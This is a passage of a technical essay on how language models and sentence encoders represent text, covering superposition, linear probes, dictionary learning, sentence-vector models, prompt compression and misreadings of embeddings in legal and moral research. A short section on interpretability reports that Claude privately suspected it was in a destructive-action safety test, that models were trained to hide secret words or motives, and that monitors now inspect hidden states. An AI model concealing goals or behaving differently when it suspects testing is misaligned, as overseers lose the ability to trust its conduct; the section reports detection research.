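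The hundredfold growth also assumes the worst case, in which all the interference adds up in the same direction. If the overlaps have random signs, they partly cancel, and ten times as many active features need only about ten times as many dimensions. The random-vector model that S and colleagues used to explain the LIMIT scores fits this milder case, since its errors depend on the number of dimensions divided by the number of likes. In both cases, a 4,096-number vector is more crowded when it represents a long text than when it represents one token.

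A search engine also has fewer ways to deal with the crowding. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the score of a document vector f for a query vector q is

q · f = Σᵢ zᵢ (q · aᵢ)

The query vector acts as a linear probe, so the score includes any interference the probe picks up. This problem is separate from the limit on which sets of documents a query can rank first. A language model also takes dot products with its hidden states, but it can process the results in later layers and use the hidden states of other tokens.

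### Similar vectors with readable differences

Because directions and probes are distinct, linear probes can also read two features separately even when the features' directions have a high cosine. For example, the directions (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9, yet the probes (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) read the two features without error. The cosine is high because the directions share a large first coordinate, which both probes give zero weight.

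Garg and colleagues prove that this can happen to all features at once. Every pair of features can have nearly parallel directions, and every probe can be almost perpendicular to its own feature's direction, while the readings stay accurate. For a fixed degree of this distortion, about k² log m dimensions are still enough. However, the arrangement requires long vectors. If all directions and probes have lengths close to 1, the readings can be accurate only if each probe lines up with its own feature's direction and different features have nearly perpendicular directions.

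A cosine similarity of 0.9 between a language model's hidden states for a rule and its negation would therefore be weak evidence that the model cannot tell them apart. The same number matters directly for a search system that ranks by cosine, because the system uses no other information about the document.

### Features that are not single directions

Not everyone accepts that models store features as directions. Garg and colleagues point to several alternatives. Engels and colleagues argued that some features need more than one dimension, such as the days of the week, which can lie on a circle. A circle suits calculations with weekdays because moving three days ahead is the same rotation from any starting day, even when it crosses into a new week, as from Saturday to Tuesday.

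Suppose the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle. No linear probe can read them as the numbers 1 to 7, because any weighted sum of the two coordinates rises and then falls around the circle. But a probe along Thursday's direction gives 1 for Thursday and 0.62 for Wednesday and Friday, so a threshold can still pick out Thursday. The circle is therefore a problem for the claim that every feature is one direction, but less of a problem for identifying the day with linear probes.

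Csordás and colleagues found a more extreme exception to linear representation in small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence. These networks distinguished positions in the sequence by the size of their activations, much as place value works in a decimal number, rather than by using a separate direction for each. The finding matters most for models that must fit a whole sequence into one state, which a transformer with a cache has less need to do.

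Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, suggest that curved arrangements can also come from ordinary linear features. If each day of the week has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and a text about one day also slightly activates the days before and after it, the vectors for the week form a loop, although each feature is still a single direction. Peng and colleagues found small sets of features that reproduce such curves for dates and for colour codes. A circle in the data could therefore come from either a single circular feature or several linear ones.

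### Looking for the same features in different dictionaries

Peng and colleagues also tried to test the linear hypothesis more directly. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Critics distrust these dictionaries because they change with the random starting point of training, and because a broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into narrower ones in a larger one. It is therefore unclear whether the features are present in the model or are produced by the autoencoder.

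Peng and colleagues prove that if exact, sparse features exist and texts combine them in enough different ways, no other dictionary is equally efficient. Any smaller dictionary that still reproduces every vector exactly must use at least twice as many features for some texts. They also show that dictionaries that are too small should still recover the most common features, and that larger ones should add rarer features without losing the common ones.

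They tested this on two sentence encoders, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which averages the fourteen vectors of the hospital rule. For each encoder, they trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features on embeddings of 90 million texts. In the dictionaries with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary.

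Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. The shared proportion was at most 15%, and usually around 1%, for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which the data vary most. Similar training data can't easily explain that difference, because both methods used the same data.

One feature in a small Gemini dictionary responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, which looks like an arbitrary mixture. In the largest dictionary, separate features covered these meanings, so at least in this case, the mixing came from the small dictionary having too few features.

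These results are good evidence that much of a pooled vector consists of stable linear features, some of them very specific. Both encoders had features for mechanical bearings, trigonometric half-angle identities and species of milkvetch, so a sentence embedding evidently keeps more than a general topic. But about 30% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries did not persist, and a dictionary only approximates the vectors, so something non-linear may remain in the part it leaves out. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual streams of language models as a natural next step.

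Their theory requires only that some method, linear or not, can recover the features. The dictionaries keep only the largest readings and set the rest to zero, so they compare features with one another, which separate linear probes cannot do. The largest dictionaries allowed 128 active features out of 131,072. For those sizes, with all constants set to 1, the formulas give about 890 dimensions for non-linear reading and at least 23,000 for linear reading, while the two encoders have 3,072 and 4,096. Different constants could easily change this comparison, but the dictionaries may work partly because they do not read each feature separately.

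### Neurons and the residual stream

Another dispute from October 2026 concerns whether superposition explains why single neurons, the internal units of a feed-forward layer, seem to have several unrelated functions. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it does not, and that what looked like arbitrary mixing is mostly one idea that branches into related ones during training. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity, have one main function.

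Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the sceptics, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He also doubts that understanding part of what each neuron does can guarantee a complete picture, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports.

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, the residual stream still has a capacity problem. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain that each neuron adds one fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. They report that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. GPT-2 XL, one of the models that Cammarata re-examined, has 307,200 neurons and a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. That is 192 vectors per dimension, so they can't all be perpendicular, even if each has a clear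 meaning. The interference between them depends on which neurons are active together and how many.

### Reading a vector with a language model

Because linear probes can miss information, some researchers now use a language model to read hidden states. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. The prompt contains a question and placeholder tokens, and the system inserts the hidden states at the placeholders. The tests included recovering secret words from models trained to hide them.

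*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses no questions. One copy of a model turns a hidden state into a written explanation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that explanation alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. The reward does not require the explanation to be true or even readable, but in three Claude models the explanations became more informative during training.

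In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet, and the explanations mention "rabbit" as the planned rhyme before the model has written it. In a safety test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the explanations indicated in 16% of cases that the model suspected a test, though it never wrote this down. In real conversations, the rate was below 1%.

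In another experiment, an automated auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a model that the researchers had trained to misbehave. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with these explanations and less than 3% of the time with other tools. The success rate is modest, but the auditor had no access to the training data that produced the motive.

A language model used as the reader can compute more than weighted sums, so the bound on linear reading does not apply to it. Its answers also draw on its own knowledge of language, which makes them harder to interpret. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) distinguishes explanations that leave out information from explanations that add plausible details the hidden state does not support. In one of Anthropic's examples, an explanation incorrectly described the text as containing phrases like "Wearing my white jacket". According to *From Correlation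 to Cause* (2026), such false claims about the context do not become less common with training.

The reconstruction step only partly guards against inaccurate or incomplete explanations. An explanation that left out most of the hidden state would probably produce a poor reconstruction, but a wrong detail might make little difference if the reconstructed vector still pointed in roughly the right direction. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* uses a stricter check, in which a separate model answers questions about the original text using only the recovered text.

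An oracle can also fail to report information that a hidden state contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes what a hidden state contains from what an oracle can put into words. So if an oracle leaves out the word "unless", the hidden state may still contain the exception, and even if the oracle includes the exception, its answer may be a guess.

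### Limits of the probe and limits of the model

Better linear tools can also reveal information that earlier ones missed. The Jacobian lens is a linear map that researchers at Anthropic use to translate hidden states from intermediate layers into words. They compute it by averaging how small changes in a hidden state affect the model's output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar hidden states and giving little weight to groups that produced poor readings. The new version is still a single linear map per layer, but it more reliably finds the intermediate results that a model uses in its reasoning. The models had not changed, so at least some of the earlier misses were due to the original lens.

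Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities, partly because models increasingly work without writing down their reasoning. The team previously aimed to fully understand the mechanisms inside neural networks. It now concentrates more on work that can help AI safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect hidden states directly (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. To do that, a model must store intermediate results in its hidden states and use them in later steps, whether or not an observer can read them.

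Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information the probe finds, as with the direction for "not" in Llama's early layers.

Linear reading does limit the model itself at certain steps. The model computes queries, keys, values, the inputs to the feed-forward units and the scores for the next token as weighted sums of a hidden state's coordinates, after some rescaling. Interference can therefore disturb any of these steps. The softmax bottleneck comes from computing the next-token scores this way.

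But the bound by Garg and colleagues applies to a vector from which linear probes can read every feature accurately in every possible combination. A model doesn't need such a vector, because it processes only the combinations that occur in real text and can work despite errors in features that don't affect its next step. Garg and colleagues also point out that a layer has only as many linear probes as neurons, far fewer than the features its input could hold. A layer can combine several features in one probe and leave others for later layers. Garg and colleagues have not worked out how much two layers could recover, or how a series of layers can best use features stored this way.

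## Language models that do replace text with single vectors

A language model that keeps an entry for every token can go back to the "unless" in the hospital rule. Some language models instead turn each sentence or passage into one or a few vectors and discard the tokens, so the objections to pooling apply to them too, even though they generate text.

People build such models mainly to save computation and memory. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the length. If an encoder turns each of s chunks of an n-token text into one vector, and a decoder reads only those vectors, the numbers of comparisons are roughly

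encoder: s × (n/s)²

decoder: s²

Badger calculates that the best number of chunks for a text of n tokens is n^(2/3). For a million tokens, that means 10,000 chunks of 100 tokens each. The encoder and the decoder then make about 100 million comparisons each, while attention over the whole text would need about a trillion.

### Predicting the next sentence

*Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) introduced Meta's Large Concept Model, which uses vectors for input and output. A program splits the text into sentences, and a frozen sentence encoder called SONAR turns each one into a vector. A transformer reads these vectors and generates a vector for the next sentence, and a frozen decoder turns that vector into words.

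The transformer can attend to any earlier sentence, including the hospital rule, but only as a whole. It can't attend to "unless" separately, so it has to get the exception from the same vector as everything else in the rule.

SONAR's vectors preserve wording better than one might expect, because SONAR learned to translate and reconstruct sentences through a single vector. Barrault and colleagues used BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for shared word sequences, to measure how closely decoded sentences matched the originals. On web text, the original decoder scored 75.7, and a decoder retrained on slightly noisy vectors scored 87.5. Both used the same encoder, so the original decoder had probably missed information in the vectors, though the new one may also have become better at predicting typical English.

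Predicting the next vector was harder. The simplest method trains the model to minimise the squared distance to the true next vector. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, "yes" with the vector (1, 0) and "no" with the vector (−1, 0). If the model always predicts (1, 0), its error is 0 half the time and 4 otherwise, which averages 2. If it always predicts (0, 0), its error is always 1. Training therefore favours the midpoint, which may not correspond to any sensible sentence. A token-level model doesn't have this problem because it can give "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each.

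The experiments fit this explanation. On short stories, the model trained this way came closer to the true next vector than the other versions, but the stories it generated scored only 0.48 for coherence on a scale from 0 to 1. Two versions used diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, and can produce one continuation instead of an average of several. They scored 0.94 and 0.97. A token-level model of similar size scored 0.98.

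Barrault and colleagues then trained a diffusion version with 7 billion parameters. Its summaries of news articles overlapped with the reference summaries slightly more than those of Llama-3.1-8B did (36.5 against 35.0 on ROUGE-L). When the documents were about 5,000 words long and the summaries a twentieth of that, it scored 26.9 and Llama scored 37.7. The sentence vectors may not have caused this gap, because the model was trained on few long documents, and Llama may have been trained on some of the test material.

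Exact details are a clearer weakness. Barrault and colleagues added noise to SONAR vectors and checked how much of the meaning remained after decoding. The most fragile 5% of vectors typically came from links, references, unique identifiers, numbers and text that mixed languages. SONAR can often reproduce such text from an exact vector, but a model that predicts the vector slightly wrong may output a different number.

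### Successors to the Large Concept Model

Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (*SONAR-LLM*, 2025) kept the sentence vectors but changed the training objective. Their model predicts a vector, passes it through SONAR's decoder and learns from the probabilities the decoder gives to the correct tokens. They trained several kinds of model on simple children's stories and had GPT-4o grade the continuations out of 10. These are the scores for the largest models, which have 900 million parameters.

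| Model | Grammar | Coherence | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level language model | 9.1 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Large Concept Model, diffusion | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Large Concept Model, squared distance | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The last three models all work with SONAR vectors, so the large differences among them come from how they learn to predict those vectors. The token-level model still did best.

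Dragunov and colleagues also trained a larger SONAR-LLM to find numbers hidden in long texts. It gave the exact number 21.6% of the time with the decoder frozen and 41% when they trained the decoder too. The same frozen encoder produced the input vectors both times, so some of the numbers the model missed with the decoder frozen were recoverable from those vectors.

Meta's successor, Spectrum, uses sentence vectors only for the input document. As *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) describes, a six-layer encoder processes the document's vectors, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters attends to the encoder's output while it writes ordinary tokens. The user's question also stays in tokens. Spectrum compresses the document by a factor of about 20, assuming sentences average 20 tokens.

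As a preliminary test, the researchers trained a version of Spectrum to reproduce whole documents from their sentence vectors. On 100 articles averaging 6,725 characters, it reached a BLEU score of 99.71. One vector per sentence can therefore preserve nearly all of a document's wording if the encoder and decoder are good enough. A search encoder that uses one vector for the whole article has far less room to store that wording.

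On a reading-comprehension test in 122 language varieties, Spectrum scored 61.9%, compared with 53.0% for the Llama model it was built on and 63.1% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Much of its advantage over the original Llama seems to come from an encoder that covers many more languages. On an English test of choosing the right ending for a passage, Spectrum did somewhat worse than the original Llama.

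The best search encoders don't necessarily produce the best inputs for such models. In *Less Mature is More Adaptable for Sentence-level Language Modeling*, Sancheti, Dale and colleagues (2025) gave small transformers one vector per sentence and trained them on tasks such as putting shuffled sentences in order. Plain averages of BERT's hidden states worked better overall than vectors from SBERT, an encoder trained extensively to compare sentences. For ordering sentences from scientific abstracts, encoders that scored higher on MTEB, the standard embedding benchmark, tended to do worse (rank correlation −0.53). The correlation was weakly positive for everyday stories, so MTEB scores are at best a poor guide to choosing an encoder for these models.

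Some recent models predict "concepts" but still use tokens. ConceptLM, from *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026), compresses token states into concept states and predicts the next concept, but its decoder also receives the token states. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes an 8.9-billion-parameter model of this kind, trained on several trillion tokens. The objections to pooling don't apply to these models in the same way, because the concept vectors don't replace the tokens.

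### Compressing a passage before it enters the prompt

A system can also keep an ordinary language model and compress only the text that the model reads. *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (2026) gives the usual procedure. The compressor, itself a language model, receives the input embeddings of the N tokens in a passage, followed by K learned vectors that stand for no word:

[E(x₁), …, E(x_N), g₁, …, g_K]

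In each layer, attention can carry information from the passage to the last K positions. After the final layer, the system keeps the K states at those positions and discards the other N. It then puts the K vectors into another model's prompt in place of the passage.

*In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (2023), or ICAE, uses a lightly modified copy of a language model to compress text into vectors. The original model, with its weights unchanged, takes these vectors as input. The copy is trained first to produce vectors from which the original model can reproduce or continue a text, and then vectors from which it can answer questions.

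With K = 1, this amounts to last-token pooling, with a learned vector as the last token. Like a search encoder, the compressor encodes the text before it receives the question. But a language model can then process the vector in all its layers, instead of only computing its cosine similarity with another vector.

*FlexComp* (Zhao, Miao et al., 2026) compares three compressors built on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Each turns chunks of 510 tokens into 34, 10 or 1 vectors. The table shows how well the answers matched the correct ones, from 0 to 100, averaged over six question-answering datasets that were also used for training.

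| Compressor | 34 vectors | 10 vectors | 1 vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAE | 44.7 | 41.2 | 36.9 |
| 500xCompressor | 49.1 | 43.1 | 34.6 |
| SAC | 54.9 | 46.3 | 39.1 |

Scores fall with fewer vectors, but by less than one might expect from a 34-fold reduction. Zhao and colleagues also trained a single compressor to work at all three sizes. Of the training questions it could answer reasonably well with 34 vectors, 61% could be answered about as well with one, while 21% needed all 34. Some of the questions that needed only one vector may concern the passage's main point or facts the model had already learned. In some cases, the model answered correctly with one vector but not with 34, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to misleading surface details.

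The survey *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) reports a similar division for gist tokens, a related method that stores a prompt in a few learned tokens. They lose almost nothing on questions about long documents but fail systematically on artificial recall tests, for instance when the content is surprising. An exception such as "unless the patient agrees" could be lost in the same way, since it is hard to predict from the rest of the rule.

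*From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), another survey, points out that when an answer is wrong, it is difficult to tell which facts the vectors preserved or where the information was lost. The vectors are also tied to a particular model, so this kind of compression is hard to use with closed models that accept only text.

### What changes when a model learns to copy

Badger's experiments help separate the effect of the vector format from that of the training objective. In these memory models, an encoder turns each 256-token chunk into one vector, and a decoder predicts the next token from the vectors of earlier chunks and the tokens of the current one. To test the memory, Badger had the decoder repeat a 512-token passage that it had received only as vectors. At each step, Badger gave it the correct preceding tokens, so it could have predicted many tokens correctly without using the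 vectors.

| Training objective | Next-token accuracy on ordinary text | Accuracy when copying |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 43.15% | 43.65% |
| Next token and copying | 42.07% | 86.1% |

After training on next-token prediction alone, the model copied about as many tokens as it would have predicted without the vectors, so they hardly helped. Adding copying to the objective nearly doubled the copying score and lowered the ordinary prediction score by about one point. The format was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the poor copying after next-token training alone.

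The decoder also has to learn to use the vectors. When Badger froze an encoder that had learned to store its input almost perfectly, a decoder trained only to predict the next token copied just 42.6%. Training the decoder first to reconstruct text from the vectors, without any tokens to help, and then to copy solved much of this problem.

The 86.1% overstates how much of the passage the model could reproduce from the vectors alone. Without the preceding tokens, the decoder's accuracy was 50.6%, or 52.6% with a frozen encoder. Learning to copy also brought only small gains on practical tasks. The code completion score rose from 13.2 to 16.5, but answering questions from several documents didn't improve.

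Copying is also not always the best training objective. *Linear-Time Context Compression with State-Space Encoding* (2026) reports that SAC's designers left out the usual reconstruction training because they found it interferes with features the language model needs later. SAC scored highest in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, though it also differs from ICAE in other ways. Tarasov and colleagues likewise found that vectors that let a model recite a passage perfectly made the model worse at using that passage.

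An ordinary language model can still work when its last-token state is incomplete, because the tokens remain in its cache, but a memory model can't recover information that its vector omits.

### Fixed-size memory and hybrids

Recurrent and state-space models don't divide the text into passages. Like linear attention, they add each token to a memory of fixed size, but they can also let the older contents fade. In a simple version, the memory S after token t is

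Sₜ = aₜ Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

where aₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old memory survives when the model adds the token's key kₜ and value vₜ. If it is always 0.9, the contribution of "unless" shrinks to about 0.5% of its original strength after 50 more tokens. At 0.999, 95% remains, but so does most of the interference from other tokens.

Mamba makes the memory update depend on the current token, so it can learn to keep the memory through unimportant words and clear it when the subject changes.

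Other designs add a limited memory to a transformer. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* describes two of them. AutoCompressors read a long text in segments and pass summary vectors from each segment to the next. Infini-attention combines attention to nearby tokens with a compressed memory of older ones, so a recent "unless" is still available as a token, but one from much earlier in the text may remain only in the compressed memory.

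Hybrids such as Qwen3.6-27B also compress the text to a fixed size in most of their layers, but they still have a cache with an entry for every token. The hybrids that Afendulev and colleagues tested needed such a cache for exact lookup. A hybrid that keeps its cache is therefore not equivalent to a sentence encoder. Spectrum has no such cache for the words of its input document, so it has to recover "unless" from the vector of the whole sentence.

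## How the two kinds of representation are confused

Spectrum and an ordinary chatbot can represent the same hospital rule with quite different vectors. People who write about language models often don't specify which vectors they mean, so a finding about one kind is mistaken for a finding about another.

Writers confuse the two kinds of representation in at least four ways. Some assume that a language model computes with ready-made word vectors. Some measure a sentence encoder's output and report it as a language model's representation of the text. Others average a language model's hidden states and treat the result as the model's representation. And some infer from a model's good answers that its vectors are good.

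### Ready-made word vectors

Alvarado's essay *What Large Language Models Know* (*Critical AI*, 2024) explains language models through GloVe, a collection of word vectors from Stanford. GloVe's vectors come from counts of how often words occur near each other, and a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. Alvarado's sample vectors have fifty numbers each, and the words most similar to "queen" in that collection include "princess", "lady" and "king".

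According to Alvarado, a language model converts its input into "embeddings drawn from a pretrained model, such as one of the GloVe models". Attention then turns these into vectors that depend on context.

Alvarado is right about attention but wrong about where the input embeddings come from. A large language model learns them together with its other weights, usually starting from random numbers. After each prediction, training adjusts the row of every token that contributed to it:

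new row = old row − η × gradient

The gradient measures how the prediction error would change if each number in the row increased slightly, and η is a small step size. If the model gives "relative" too low a probability after "Staff must not share a record with a", the correction changes the rows for "share" and "record" and the layers' weights.

*How LLMs Work*, an undated course text, describes the embedding table in OpenAI's GPT-3 as having about 50,000 rows of 12,288 numbers, or 614 million numbers in all. Training adjusts these numbers like any other weights. A fifty-number GloVe vector would not fit into this table. The original transformer of 2017, which Alvarado cites, also learned its input embeddings. The mistake is understandable, because many earlier neural networks did start from ready-made word vectors.

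Part of the essay depends on this mistake. Alvarado calls word vectors the main material that training turns into a language model, and therefore a guide to what the model can know. But the model trains on the text itself, with the words in order. A table of words that appear within two words of each other, like the one in Alvarado's example, can't record that "unless" limits a "not" seven words earlier. A language model can learn such connections, even if it starts from GloVe vectors, because they help it predict what comes next.

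Alvarado's argument about reference and truth starts from the distributional hypothesis, the idea that we can infer a word's meaning from the words that occur around it. A system built on this idea learns how words relate to each other but not how they relate to things. It also has no means of checking whether its sentences are true, so any true sentence it produces is true by accident. The argument doesn't depend on GloVe and applies equally to input embeddings learned by predicting text, since they too come from text alone.

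The argument can still be disputed. One reply is that people used the words in the training text to refer to things, and a model's words may inherit this connection. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* rejects a similar reply and argues that the outputs lack meaning because models lack the right intentions, though people can still gain knowledge from the outputs. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge. The premise that models can't check their claims has also weakened since 2024, because many chatbots can now look up sources or run code. None of these points depends on where the input embeddings come from.

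Other introductions also focus on word vectors. The textbook *Deep Learning and Large Language Models* describes language models as deep-learning models that "can create word embeddings". *Taking AI into the Tunnels*, an essay in the art journal e-flux, says that attention finds what matters in a text and that embeddings represent "all linguistic elements". These descriptions fit the lookup table, but a reader could easily miss that a word's vector changes in every layer.

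### What counts as a flood

After the New Orleans levees broke during Hurricane Katrina, insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded floods. Policyholders argued that "flood" might not cover water released by human negligence. A federal appeals court ruled that the word covered any inundation, whatever the cause.

*Generative Interpretation* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2023) used this case to introduce its proposal that courts consult large language models about what contracts mean. Arbel and Hoffman measured the distance between the vector of a clause about flood damage and the vectors of phrases naming various causes. Natural and human causes were mixed together, while the nonsensical "flood caused by joy" was farther away than floods caused by rainfall or a storm. They saw this as "objective, cheap support" for the view that floods can have unnatural causes.

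Arbel and Hoffman describe their instrument as an "open-source LLM tool", but they used it to measure the output of sentence encoders. In a footnote, they explain that they "relied on the embeddings of the ten top performing models" on the MTEB leaderboard and calculated cosine distances. MTEB ranks models by the quality of their embeddings, and they used its ranking for the task of judging whether two texts match.

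A small distance means that two texts are alike in ways the encoders' training rewarded, which often means they share a topic. "The policy covers levee failures" and "The policy does not cover levee failures" would probably both be close to the flood clause. The distances may show that people write about natural and man-made floods in similar ways, which is relevant to ordinary meaning, but they don't show how a language model would apply the clause. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that the method is fragile, which is why they used ten models. They also acknowledge that it can't determine whether a word is unambiguous.

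Elsewhere, the same article does test a language model. Under a prenuptial agreement, the length of a marriage was measured up to the filing for divorce, but the wife had filed, withdrawn and filed again years later. When asked which filing counted, OpenAI's davinci-003 gave "second" a probability of 94.72% as the next word and "first" 0.68%.

Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, repeated this test with a later version of the model, which gave "first" more than twice the probability of "second". When the answer used the phrase "the date of the … filing", "second" became five times as likely as "first". They also asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping", and got the opposite answer to the one a federal judge had received. The answer depended heavily on how the model had happened to word its definition of landscaping earlier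 in the response.

These results are evidence about language models, and their cause doesn't apply to sentence encoders, which don't write answers whose first words influence the rest. On the flood case, however, Grimmelman and colleagues repeat the confusion. They describe the vectors as those that language models use to represent words and phrases, and cite papers on word vectors from 2013, before the transformer existed. Their objection that changes in technical details alter the result is a good reason to distrust the distances, but it doesn't show that a chatbot would misread the policy.

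Omri Ben-Shahar's favourable review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, mentions the Katrina litigation and then credits "the LLM algorithm" with finding the words that matter most in a sentence. Readers would have little reason to suspect that the Katrina result came from a system other than an LLM.

*Prompting from the bench* (2025) avoids this confusion because its evidence and its conclusion concern the same models. It compares language models' answers to legal questions with people's answers to similar ones, and finds a moderate correlation at best. It concludes that the models aren't ready to be used for judging ordinary meaning.

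### A moral direction

Research on moral norms provides a clearer test, because one group measured the vectors both before and after training for sentence embeddings. The work began with Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*. They put 54 verbs, such as "lie" and "help", into questions like "Should I lie?" and averaged the embeddings of the questions for each verb. They then calculated the direction m in which these averages varied most. For any phrase with the embedding u, the moral score is

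score = u · m

rescaled so that "kill people" gets −1. "Killing time" scored 0.4 and "greeting my friend" 0.8. Across the test phrases, the scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the yes-or-no judgments of 234 people recruited online. Schramowski and colleagues concluded that BERT has a moral direction and that large language models reflect human norms.

The vectors come from SBERT, according to the caption of a diagram of their method ("In our experiments, we use SBERT"). SBERT is a version of BERT retrained as a sentence encoder, so the direction could come from BERT's original training, the retraining or both.

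Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) separated these possibilities in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*. They first averaged the token vectors of several models not trained as sentence encoders, then retrained some of the models on pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other. The table shows the correlations with human judgments in English.

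| Model | Average of token vectors | After training as a sentence encoder |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, multilingual | −0.30 | 0.86 |
| English-only model | −0.13 | 0.86 |
| mBERT, multilingual | 0.65 | not reported |

Hämmerl and colleagues state that finding the direction "does not work well for mean-pooled token representations". They also avoided relying on an existing multilingual encoder because it had been trained to give translations of the same sentence similar representations, so any agreement between languages might have come from that training.

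The original models may have learned something about norms despite the low correlations. Averaging may have hidden the information, or the direction of greatest variation may have mostly reflected other differences between the questions. The retraining data had no labels for right and wrong, so the encoders probably drew partly on what the models had already learned. But at least for XLM-R and the English-only model, the single direction that matches people's judgments appeared only after retraining.

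Hämmerl and colleagues still draw conclusions about language models from the retrained versions. They report, for example, that the models rely on individual words and misunderstand negation. Both results fit what others have found in sentence encoders, but they are weak evidence about how a chatbot would judge "You should not help a thief".

Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024), in *Morality is Non-Binary*, describe the earlier result more precisely, as a moral direction in sentence embeddings. They looked for ten moral elements, such as care, harm, fairness and cheating, in embeddings of tweets. The elements formed no visible clusters when they trained an encoder without labels, but formed clear ones when they used human labels. With labels, the average similarity was 81.2 between tweets about care and 4.7 between tweets about care and tweets about cheating. They warn that training without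 labels isn't enough to capture the complexity of morality, but their experiment supports this only for the contrastive method they used. They didn't test next-token prediction, which also needs no human labels.

Schramowski and colleagues used SBERT's moral direction to filter the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Before GPT-2 chose each word, SBERT scored the text with each candidate added, and the system removed the candidates that led to low scores. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, the filter reduced the chance of at least one toxic text among several from 43% to 7%. The filter uses GPT-2's text and not its hidden states, so it works whether or not GPT-2 has a moral direction of its own.

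### An average reported as the model's state

Researchers can also examine the right model but mistake a summary of its vectors for what the model uses. Wang and colleagues compared image captions using the tokens that Qwen3-14B generated about them. To turn hidden states into "a representation that reflects a language model's internal state", they averaged the last-layer states of the generated tokens.

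Qwen3 doesn't compute this average when it writes. Its next step reads the cached keys and values of every token instead.

The prompt's tokens matched the vision model's similarities less closely than the generated tokens did, but they must still have contained the relevant information from the caption, because the language model generated its description of the scene from their cached entries. Wang and colleagues similarly write that this information was less accessible in the prompt's hidden states. They also describe the choice of embedding as "a methodological choice", and their finding that different tokens carry complementary information is an argument against treating one vector as the model's state.

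Other studies show that the choice of representation strongly affects results. Averages of attention values captured sentence meaning much better than averages of hidden states from the same model. Fodor and colleagues drew their conclusion about transformers mainly from whole-sentence vectors, and three of their five models were sentence encoders.

### Good answers as evidence of good vectors

Schramowski and colleagues also make the reverse inference. They had no access to GPT-3's internal vectors, so they gave it two example questions, "Should I kill?" and "Should I love?", with answers, and then the questions from their study. Its answers matched people's 86.48% of the time, compared with 53.98% for random guessing. They took this as a sign that GPT-3 encodes moral norms and that, with access to those vectors, "one could extract its retained moral direction".

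It is reasonable to conclude that GPT-3 had some information about norms, because it couldn't have answered so well without it. It may also have had a moral direction, but its answers can't establish that. A moral direction requires a single weighted sum of one vector's coordinates to rank phrases correctly, whereas the model may reach an answer by combining information from many tokens and layers.

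In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the related assumption that models that reason better make better starting points for sentence encoders. They built encoders from ordinary language models and from versions further trained to reason by rewarding answers that a program can verify, then gave all the encoders identical contrastive training. The encoders built from reasoning models had no consistent advantage on MTEB or on BRIGHT, a search benchmark that requires reasoning. Contrastive training had made the two kinds of encoder closely resemble each other.

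Training for embeddings can also destroy the competence that people expect to find in them. *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) starts from the observation that language models can no longer generate text after they have learned to output a single embedding. Its method first restores this ability, then has the model write some reasoning r about the input x and embeds both together:

embedding = Emb(x followed by r)

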